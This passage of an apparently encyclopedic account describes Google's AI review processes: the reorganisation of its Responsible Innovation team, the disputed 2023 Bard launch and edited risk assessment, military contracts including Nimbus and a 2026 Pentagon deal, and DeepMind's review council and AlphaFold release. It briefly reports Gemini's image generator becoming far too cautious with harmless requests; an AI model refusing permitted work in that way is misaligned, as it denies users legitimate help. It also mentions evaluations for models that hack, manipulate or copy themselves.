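Google described the Responsible Innovation team's move to the compliance office in 2022 as a sign that the process had matured. The following year, it began to merge AI reviews into enterprise risk management, its system for all kinds of business risk. Google now used a company-wide process to compare early product designs with existing and likely future laws, technical standards and the AI Principles. It said the change would help it cope with the growing number of reviews and with new rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

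In April 2024, Pichai told employees about further changes in a memo titled *Building for our AI future*. Google was moving the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to bring them closer to the people who build the models. It had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety team, which was spending more on testing. Pichai did not name the Responsible Innovation team or say how many people had moved, so it is unclear from the memo whether the team stayed together.

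According to the memo, Pichai wanted the wider reorganization to speed up work, simplify decisions and make responsibility for safety clearer. These aims can fit together, because a reviewer who works beside the testers gets results sooner and a product team is less likely to get conflicting advice from several offices. Google was also standardizing its launch requirements, which should make it harder for a team to avoid a review by not asking for one.

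The drawback is that a launch process begins after somebody has decided to build something. Trust and Safety staff can check whether a product breaks Google's rules on dangerous content, but they are less well placed to ask whether Google should offer that kind of product at all, which was the question behind the decisions on face recognition and credit. Google could still ask it elsewhere, but the changes shifted the focus of its process from ethics review toward release review.

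The first yearly report after the changes came out in May 2024, with a foreword by Laurie Richardson, the vice president for Trust and Safety. Google explained in *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) that it assessed risks both in a model and in each product that used it. This is sensible, because a model safe enough for a programmer's tool may be unsuitable in an app for children.

### Who reviews launches now

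The last known public mention of the Advanced Technology Review Council is in the New York Times article of April 2023, which described a meeting held some time earlier. Google named the council in its 2021 report, but not when it explained its governance in its reports for 2022 and 2023 or in those of February 2025 and February 2026. In 2023 it referred only to oversight by senior management. There is no known announcement that the council has closed, and it may have continued in private or under another name.

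By February 2025, Google had a list of requirements for new applications. For example, applications that generated audio or video had to include a way to identify their output as AI-generated, and applications for minors might need parental controls. Executives with expertise in responsible AI then examined the test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. Google did not name these executives, who may have included some former members of the council. They also had new principles to apply, because Google rewrote its AI Principles that month.

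Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the most recent account of the review process. Applications go through the company's launch software and central risk reviews by experts, and some also go to one of several forums for particular kinds of application. Google DeepMind has its own forum, which approves the release of models. Google does not name the members of the application forums or explain what happens when a forum cannot agree.

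The AGI Futures Council is the new body closest in rank to the old council. It brings together senior managers and members of Alphabet's board of directors, whereas the earlier council apparently included no directors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The council advises the board and management on the long-term benefits and risks of such systems, including safety, security and international standards. Google gives it no role in deciding whether a particular product should launch.

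## The launch of Google's Bard chatbot in 2023

Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public on March 21, 2023, shortly after two of its reviewers reportedly recommended blocking the launch. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation team, changed their risk assessment before senior executives decided whether to launch. She has confirmed making changes but disputes their effect.

### Caution before ChatGPT

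Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020, three years before it launched Bard. Three people with knowledge of the process told The New York Times, in an April 2023 article reprinted by Communications Today, that Google considered Meena too risky to release. Google gave only a small number of people outside the company access to a later model, LaMDA.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google employees asked at a December 2022 staff meeting whether their company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, a member of the Advanced Technology Review Council, replied that chat "really strikes a need that people seem to have" but also pointed out its problems, 9to5Google (2022) reported. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes CNBC's account of the meeting, in which Dean said that Google faced more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and so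 was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

This was a commercial reason for caution as well as an ethical one. On the day of Bard's launch, Fortune (2023) similarly noted that billions of people rely on Google's search engine and that a badly behaved chatbot could hurt its advertising business. But commercial reasons can change quickly, and once people began to suggest that ChatGPT might replace search, Google also had a lot to lose by waiting.

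### The December meeting and the "Green Lane"

Google's priorities changed within nine days of ChatGPT's release, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). On a Friday, probably December 9, Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, called in four employees who had spent weeks preparing for a meeting of the executives' council about product safety. He told them the agenda had changed and they had a few days to make new slides. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, and Walker would have to persuade the council to give up its usual caution.

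The newspaper called Pichai's decision an edict, which was rare at Google. Gennai's recorded account of the council meeting is consistent with this. She quoted Walker as telling the executives, "This is the company priority," then asking for their concerns and adding, "Let's get in line."

The slides that The New York Times described in January 2023 set out plans for more than 20 new products. Google had set up a fast-track process called the "Green Lane" to push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. It also planned to let development teams carry out some reviews themselves and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. The slides named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, according to Deccan Herald's reprint of the article. These don't include the risk of a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice, though the slides made safety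 a priority for the planned search chatbot.

Google planned to accept more risk as well as speed up reviews, so it was also lowering its standard. Faster review alone is not necessarily worse, since a simple product may spend most of its review waiting for someone to read the file. No published account says whether Bard itself went through the Green Lane.

Gennai prepared her team for lower standards that December. Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories, and in some, such as child safety, they still had to reach 100%. On fairness, she told the team, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and still launch. This account comes from Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Accepting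 an imperfect fairness score is defensible, because no chatbot treats every group perfectly, but changing the passing score because a competitor has launched a product is harder to defend.

The workers also told Bloomberg that managers had instructed ethics and safety staff not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to get them canceled. In January, the responsible AI team lost at least three people in company-wide layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles.

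Managers told the people building Bard to work at "Bard speed". Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and a feature that once took a quarter to prepare now took a week. Some employees found the new pace invigorating. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw positive changes coming from the pressure.

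### What employees found

Google unveiled Bard in February, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer during the demonstration. A Google employee who worked on AI told Fortune (2023) that the company had sped up its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". That month another employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

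Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". One wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

Bloomberg saw screenshots of these comments, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But testers tend to share the worst answers they get, and without a count of all the answers, it is impossible to say how often they were dangerous. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others had long argued that Google should release new technology early because public feedback would improve it faster.

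### The edited risk assessment

Gennai's team had already documented that chatbots could invent facts, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted their assessment of Bard. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that the reviewers recommended blocking the launch because they believed Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. The newspaper's sources said Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down how severe the risks were.

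Bloomberg reported later in April that Gennai had "overruled" the evaluation, also citing people familiar with the matter. In 2024, Fox Business' *Former Google employee* reported a similar account from a former high-level employee. All of these sources were anonymous, and the three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. The total numbers of people interviewed also do not show how many knew about the edit. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees, some of whom worked at Microsoft, and most of Bloomberg's 18 interviewees may have known only about the general mood at Google.

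### The replies from Gennai and Google

Gennai told The New York Times by email that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration."

Gennai told Bloomberg in a statement that the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business. That group "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", on the condition that Google continued the model's pre-training, strengthened its guardrails and added suitable disclaimers. Gennai did not name the group, but it was probably the Advanced Technology Review Council or some of its members, because Google had described the council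 as executives from the same three parts of the company.

Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. People had to apply for access, and at first only those in the United States and Britain could. Two Google vice presidents called Bard "an early experiment" in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023). Google said it had built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content, and it put a "Google It" button below the chat to encourage users to check Bard's answers.

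Critics doubted that calling Bard an "experiment" meant much. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in 2021, called the label "a PR trick" that helped large companies avoid responsibility if something went wrong, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT*. Mitchell had reason to be angry with Google, but employees similarly told Bloomberg that by December, Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. If so, Google chose the label months before the two reviewers wrote their assessment, and the label is weak evidence that their objections changed the launch. The limit on who could use Bard is better evidence that some internal criticism had an effect.

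In 2024 Google told Fox Business that the claims were old, came from one former employee and misrepresented how it launched AI products. In 2023, however, The New York Times had two sources for the accusation about the edit.

### An override or a normal escalation

Gennai's replies contradict the accusation less than they seem to. She did not deny removing the recommendation, but explained why she thought it should not have been there. She and the anonymous sources disagree more directly about the risks, but both accounts could be true, because she could have added risks to the list while describing some as less severe.

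Much of the case looks like a normal escalation. Google usually escalated decisions that could affect several products, and a chatbot that might end up in the search engine was an obvious example. Gennai was responsible for her team's work, and managers routinely correct their employees' drafts. The reviewers may also have made mistakes. Even one of Gennai's critics, the former employee who spoke to Fox Business, complained that many reviewers had no technical background and did not understand the products they reviewed. This makes Gennai's claim about inaccurate assumptions more plausible.

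The weakest part of her defense is the claim that reviewers had no say in whether an experiment went ahead. According to Google, reviewers gave "launch guidance" in 2022, and even AI Test Kitchen, an openly experimental app, needed several reviews. Google may have made an exception for Bard or changed the rule over the winter, but the two reviewers apparently did not know about any such change, because they wrote a recommendation.

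The former employee told Fox Business that Gennai's explanation was false. But two of Bloomberg's sources said most ethics reviews of products were voluntary, and Google wrote that a team "can request" one before launch. If the Bard team had only asked for advice, Gennai would have had more freedom to decide what the advice covered. However, the executives' council had ruled in 2021 that no large language model could launch without a full review, which would normally include an opinion on whether to launch.

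The most important question is what the executives knew. If Gennai told them that two reviewers wanted to block Bard, and they decided that a waiting list and disclaimers reduced the risk enough, they overrode the reviewers through a normal escalation, as they had the authority to do. If they saw only the edited version, they accepted the risk without knowing that the people assigned to assess it thought it was too high, which would be a more serious failure of the process.

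The executives must have known that some employees opposed the launch, since so many people had seen the February message. But a complaint in a chat group carries less weight than a formal recommendation from the reviewers. Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing both versions of the assessment and the notes of the executives' meeting. It would also help to know whether Google already had a written rule about reviews of experiments before March, and whether anyone had told the two reviewers about it.

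Even fully informed executives might not have felt free to refuse. If the group was the council, its members had heard Walker's message three months earlier. Some had promised then to maintain safety standards, but no one has reported that any of them opposed Bard.

Elizabeth Reid, a vice president in charge of search, testified in Google's defense at a federal antitrust trial in November 2023 and denied that the company had rushed Bard out after Microsoft announced its new Bing (Bloomberg Law, *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft*, 2023). She may well have been right about Microsoft, because Pichai had ordered the faster pace in December 2022, two months before Microsoft unveiled its chatbot. Her denial therefore does little to answer the complaint that Google hurried because of ChatGPT.

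### Bard's later record

An Associated Press reporter spent several hours with Bard in the week after the launch and found that it made mistakes but was open about its limits (Liedtke, 2023, *Google's AI-powered Bard is put to the test*). The reviewers were therefore right that Bard was inaccurate, and Bard did carry the disclaimers the executives had asked for. This does not settle the dispute, because the executives had claimed only that Bard's faults were acceptable in a limited experiment.

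Google also worked on another of the dangers Gennai's team had identified. At the end of 2023, the company reported that it had tested for situations in which users might mistake Bard for a person and had restricted how the chatbot could talk about itself. It did not say whether it had done this before the launch.

In February 2024 Google replaced Bard with Gemini (Liedtke, 2024). Later that month it had to turn off Gemini's image generator after a public backlash. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become far too cautious with harmless requests. Fox Business linked this failure to the shortcuts Google had allegedly taken with Bard. The link is weak because the two reviewers had warned about inaccurate and dangerous statements,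 while the image generator was a different feature with a different fault.

A better record would not have proved the executives right, either. If they had accepted a one in ten chance of serious harm, the launch would still have had a nine in ten chance of avoiding it, whether or not they had seen the reviewers' recommendation.

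## Google's military contracts and its review process

Some of Google's military and government contracts are worth billions of dollars. In 2025, Google executives removed the rules that reviewers could most easily have cited against such contracts.

### Project Maven and the 2018 pledges

Google adopted its rules on military work after employees protested Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to help identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract in 2018 and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot, and Google decided not to renew it. In its new AI Principles, the company ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, writes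 in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that these pledges led Google in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

Google set up its review process only after the revolt, so its reviewers had to apply bans that came out of that protest. The bans clearly covered guided missiles, but it was much less clear whether they covered cloud computing or a general-purpose AI model, whose principal purpose is not to hurt anyone, even when the customer is an army. Google's largest later contracts were for services like these.

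Project Maven continued after Google's refusal. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware. Supporters of military contracts can argue that Google gave up the money without preventing anything. Many of the protesters, though, did not want to build such a system themselves.

### The advice on Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes a confidential report from three months earlier, in which Google assessed the risks. Google estimated that a data center for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from the military, banks and other companies. It also warned that customers might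 use its services to violate human rights, including in the West Bank. Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into what customers did, and to be unable to restrict which services or information the Ministry of Defense moved to the cloud.

BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Google's Celebrity Recognition product, recommended withholding machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military. The internal report recommended that Google obtain further assurances on human rights if it went ahead. It is unclear whether Google obtained them. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Google had made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Ministry of Defense, contrary to BSR's advice.

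This was close to an override, although BSR was an outside adviser and apparently did not tell Google to refuse the whole contract. According to the internal report, Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the bid and accept the risks. The final decision therefore belonged to the executive whose division stood to earn the revenue. It is unknown whether Google Cloud's deal committee considered Nimbus.

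Reviewers would have had little power after the signing either. In a second internal report, Google noted that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years and that Google had limited ability to leave. Google also had to create a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. Reviewers outside that team might therefore have been unable to find out how the military was using the service.

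Google says its Acceptable Use Policy governs Nimbus and that the contract is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The internal documents partly support this, since they assign classified work to a separate contract, but they also list unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, under Nimbus. The Intercept (2024) had already reported that Nimbus did not operate under Google's general terms of service. When reporters asked an Israeli finance ministry lawyer whether Google could end the service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

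### A request for help with drone video

A former Google employee has accused the company of breaking its pledges in a much smaller matter. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in which the employee argued that Google had misled investors by publishing a policy it did not follow.

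In July 2024, someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google Cloud for help making Gemini, Google's main AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armored vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint calls a military contractor. Google's staff made suggestions and ran tests, and after several messages the person said the problem had resolved itself. The complaint links the request to Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence.

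Google replied that its staff had given a customer standard help with a general question. It said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, which "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". That is doubtful, because The Washington Post found that one of Google's video services tracks objects free for 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute, so $200 would pay for another 22 hours of footage. Gemini's prices may be different, but the 2018 pledges had no exception for small accounts. Google's better defense is that answering a support request is very different from building a weapon.

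The former employee said that many of their projects had gone through Google's ethics review and called the process "robust", but added that "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true." The praise makes this witness more credible than someone who thought the whole process was a sham. Still, the reviewers may never have heard of the request. Google designed the process for products, research and deals, not for questions that support staff answer in a few messages. If no rule required a review, the staff who helped did not bypass the process, but a sensitive use still reached them without review.

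Microsoft had a similar problem, but its terms of service allowed it to act. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that Microsoft's cloud held phone-call data from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's own reviewers had not discovered this. The company opened an inquiry and the next month cut off a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense from some services.

### The new principles of February 2025

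On February 4, 2025, Google removed the section of its AI Principles titled "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that the section had covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, including weapons. Google also removed its ban on surveillance that violated international norms. In the new version, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and refers to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

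Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. Fortune (2025) reported that they described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had broken its promise to limit military uses.

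Under the old principles, a reviewer who concluded that a product was a weapon could cite the ban without further argument. Now the reviewer has to weigh a project's benefits against its risks, and the sales team can argue that national security is a very large benefit. In January 2026, Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told employees that Google had a "robust process" for judging defense partnerships and that the main question was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks", according to Claw Times, which cites a recording obtained by Business Insider.

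The new requirement that benefits substantially exceed risks is demanding as written, and reviewers can still cite international law. A ban can also block a harmless project that happens to fit its wording. But the new test gives reviewers less protection than a ban when a senior executive wants a deal, because the executive can weigh the benefits differently. Hassabis later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself.

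By May 2025, Alphabet's directors had recommended that shareholders vote against an independent audit of how customers used Google's products for surveillance, censorship and military purposes. As one reason, they still cited the AI Principles as an existing safeguard, although the principles no longer included the bans on weapons and surveillance.

### The drone swarm contest

A year after the change, reviewers apparently still stopped a weapons project. Google had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but on February 11, 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records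 its reporters saw.

Google publicly gave a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective". The ethics review and resourcing could both have been reasons, and the records show only that the review came before the withdrawal. Still, Google gave up a contest in which it was doing well, which is fairly good evidence that its reviewers could influence a military project without a written ban. Even Turner, one of the company's harshest critics, concluded that the ethics review constrains the company "at least sometimes".

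The contest was a relatively easy case for reviewers because the product's purpose was obvious. It was also small for a company of Google's size. Google did not publicize the ethics review, which limited its value as a precedent because employees and future customers had no official statement that the company refused to build this kind of weapon.

### The April 2026 Pentagon agreement

On Monday, April 27, 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to reject a deal for classified military work. Google signed it at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon access to Gemini through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software use the model.

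The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* quotes a clause under which Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The government can also request changes to the model's safety settings and filters.

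*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, the clause does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, said Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that prevented a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract seemed to offer more protection against some domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of it. A limit to lawful uses could still permit what amounts in practice to mass surveillance, because current American law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and have an AI combine it into detailed profiles.

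Google would have trouble checking whether even its stated limits were followed, because the classified networks are cut off from the public internet. Turner notes that Anthropic, which had insisted on stricter terms, still did not know what part, if any, its model had played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school.

### Was there an internal review?

It is unknown whether any internal council reviewed the agreement. Lue had described a process for defense partnerships only three months earlier, and the drone contest had gone through an ethics review, so it would be surprising if nobody had reviewed a much more important deal. But Google made the deal by amending an existing contract, and an amendment is easier to treat as routine than a new sale.

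René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security who resigned over the deal, wrote to colleagues that such decisions were "just being decided by top-level management", according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He said the company neither debated nor communicated them. He did not work on AI policy, so a confidential review could have taken place without his knowledge. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many employees did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it.

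Reviewers would also have found it hard to compare benefits with risks because, unlike in the drone contest, they wouldn't have known what the customer would do. They could instead have judged the contract's terms by asking whether the limits were enforceable and who would check them.

Turner had proposed a review group to do this in a 25-page plan he wrote in the weeks before the deal. The plan included contract language and gave the group seven seats, two of them for members from Google Cloud. The group could delay a deal by up to 10 days and would advise in private. If executives overrode it, Google would have to disclose this in a yearly report to all its AI employees. Executives could not dissolve the group without giving advance notice and a list of unresolved violations.

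Turner asked Jeff Dean, the chief scientist and a former member of the Advanced Technology Review Council, to lead the group, but Dean did not take it up. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy employees to have the plan evaluated. Their junior colleagues liked it but said an answer would take months, and Turner never received one from the senior staff. This is Turner's account, and he allows that there may have been a legitimate reason he got no answer. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but the plan might still have forced executives to explain to their staff why they had accepted weaker terms.

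### The arguments for the deal

Kent Walker, who had also been on the executives' council, defended military work in a memo the day after the signing. He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). Google's spokesperson said that offering its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis had told employees in January that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", and gave cybersecurity and defense against biological threats as examples.

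The strongest part of this case is that an elected government answers to voters and courts, while a company's executives do not. If Google could veto lawful military decisions, it would have unelected power over national defense. Google also had reason to fear refusing. After Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

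However, every supplier can decide what to sell. Turner argues that Google could have helped democracies with missile defense, for example, while excluding autonomous targeting without human control, and could have walked away if the Pentagon refused those terms. The unnamed DeepMind researcher worried less about Gemini, which is too slow and large to run on a drone, than about the precedent for more capable systems. Once several companies have agreed to allow any lawful use, one of them will find it harder to ask for tighter terms.

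### Resignations and lost leverage

Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned over military contracts. In October, Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reported that the BBC had spoken to several other DeepMind workers who had recently resigned or were about to leave. Dean left in August to found a start-up, but Turner knows of no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

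The open letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, far fewer than the Maven petition. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. She also said that Google had since shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists employees could use to organize. In April 2024, Google dismissed more than 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus, according to a group representing them. DeepMind staff in Britain voted to form a union in May 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

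## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind has had a review council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, since about 2018. The council examines the lab's research, projects and collaborations and advises on whether they should go ahead. Its best-documented case is the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, and it later reviewed Gemini. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and has gradually reduced its independence. Google reorganized the lab again in August 2026, and it is unclear whether the council still exists.

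### Members and powers

The council was originally the Institutional Review Committee. According to *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), the committee met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. Its members rotated and included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and specialists in safety, security and policy. They could suggest that a team change its work, slow it down or get more outside advice.

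The council had its present name by October 2023, when DeepMind answered a British minister's questions about AI safety. According to Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the council had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so they began no later than autumn 2018, around the time Google set up its companywide reviews.

In the same document, DeepMind described the members as a rotating set of senior leaders. This may only be a change of wording, since an ethicist can also be a senior leader. If the membership did change, the council gained people who could commit their teams to a safeguard, but probably lost some who had no project to protect.

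Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated page on the lab's website, names Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, as the council's co-chairs. Ibrahim's job also covers policy, communications, and governance and ethics, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. An executive with that much authority can make sure teams take the council's advice seriously. But she also looks after the lab's public image, which gives her a reason to worry more about embarrassing projects than about harmful ones that nobody will notice.

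The council is an advisory body. In 2023 DeepMind wrote that it "makes recommendations about whether to proceed" with developing or releasing a model, and under what conditions. On its website, the lab describes the council as "advising and partnering with" research and product teams. Helping a project succeed as a partner is a different job from judging whether it should exist. DeepMind does not explain in either description who makes the final decision or what happens if a team rejects the advice, and there is no known count of the projects the council has opposed.

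### From an assessment to a recommendation

Under the process DeepMind described in 2023, its Responsible Development and Innovation team first screened each proposed model or model update for ethical and safety risks. If it found any, it worked with the developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which set out the model's risks and benefits, how they might arise, and how the developers planned to address the risks. The team updated the assessment as the model developed, sometimes with help from outside experts.

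The council considered the assessment together with test results. In 2023 DeepMind already had tests of language models for harmful content, fairness and inclusion. It was still developing tests for more dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could hack, manipulate people, or copy itself without human help.

The assessment covered benefits as well as risks and began when a model was only a proposal, so the council could ask whether DeepMind should build it at all. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less opportunity to ask this because its work usually starts with tests of an existing model.

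The council could also encourage teams to invent new safeguards. DeepMind's example is SynthID, a tool that puts an invisible mark in AI-generated images so that software can recognize them later. Google reported that it also worked on text, audio and video by February 2026. SynthID is useful, but it doesn't show that the council could prevail in a dispute with a product team, because a watermark reduces the risk of deception without requiring the team to give up its launch.

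The council's most important known case was Gemini, Google's main AI model. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news report from early 2024, DeepMind's council handled the model's ethical review instead of Google's Responsible Innovation team. DeepMind's reviewers presumably understood the model better, but leaders of the lab that built it were also judging it. There is no public account of what they recommended.

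Google had another body that might have taken a more detached view. By October 2023 it had set up a Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives, to assess new and high-risk questions about developing and releasing models. This council sounds much like the Advanced Technology Review Council, which was last mentioned publicly six months earlier, and may have replaced it. It is unclear how a case would have passed from DeepMind's council to the executives.

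### The release of AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, a problem scientists had worked on for 50 years. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing to enter it in CASP, a contest held every two years in which programs predict structures that laboratories have only recently worked out by experiment. The company realized that AlphaFold might solve the problem and had to decide how much of the system to share.

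Biologists could use the predictions to study diseases, but someone might also use them to do harm, for example with a toxic protein. DeepMind lacked expertise in many of the subjects involved, so it consulted more than 30 outside specialists in fields including biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

DeepMind was initially cautious about accidental and deliberate harm. Discussions with experts persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained, such as having to produce a protein once its shape is known. Many of the experts argued strongly that free and widespread access would do the most good. The assessment applied only to AlphaFold as it then was, and DeepMind accepted that it would need to evaluate future advances carefully.

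The experts also persuaded DeepMind to include the low-confidence AlphaFold structures it had considered leaving out. A biologist who trusted a wrong structure could waste months, but the experts explained that scientists needed to see uncertain predictions too, as long as each part carried a clear measure of confidence. A biologist could then use the reliable parts and find another method for the rest.

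Another concern was that the release might help well-funded fields most. Diseases that mainly affect poorer countries often get little research money, and the people studying them might have less time and equipment to use the predictions. The experts encouraged DeepMind to support these researchers directly.

The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with the program's source code, and soon added an online tool that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to open a free database that at first included every protein in the human body. By September 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all known proteins, with prominent labels for high and low confidence. DeepMind also formed partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases and on enzymes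 that break down plastic.

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that, according to the assessment, "the benefits far outweigh any risks". TIME, which quoted him, also reported on researchers at a drug discovery company who had found that small changes to their own algorithm made it design toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade," they wrote. Their program did a different job from AlphaFold, but they had missed the danger despite decades in the field, which supports DeepMind's decision to consult outsiders before the release.

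The AlphaFold review is good evidence that consultation can change a plan, because DeepMind kept predictions it had considered removing. It is weaker evidence of the committee's influence. In DeepMind's account, the outside experts supplied the arguments and the committee endorsed the result. DeepMind does not mention any condition that the committee added against the developers' wishes. There was also little conflict to resolve, since many of the experts wanted an open release and the release brought DeepMind great prestige.

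DeepMind's own staff, including Ibrahim, wrote the account more than a year after the first release, when hundreds of thousands of people had visited the database. They said they knew of no misuse or harm. That is mildly reassuring, but anyone who used AlphaFold to design a toxin would be unlikely to report it.

DeepMind returned to the subject for a more capable version in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024), which distinguishes natural, accidental and deliberate biological threats but notes that they can be hard to tell apart. For example, people have sometimes deliberately made a natural outbreak worse.

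### Extreme risks and the Frontier Safety Framework

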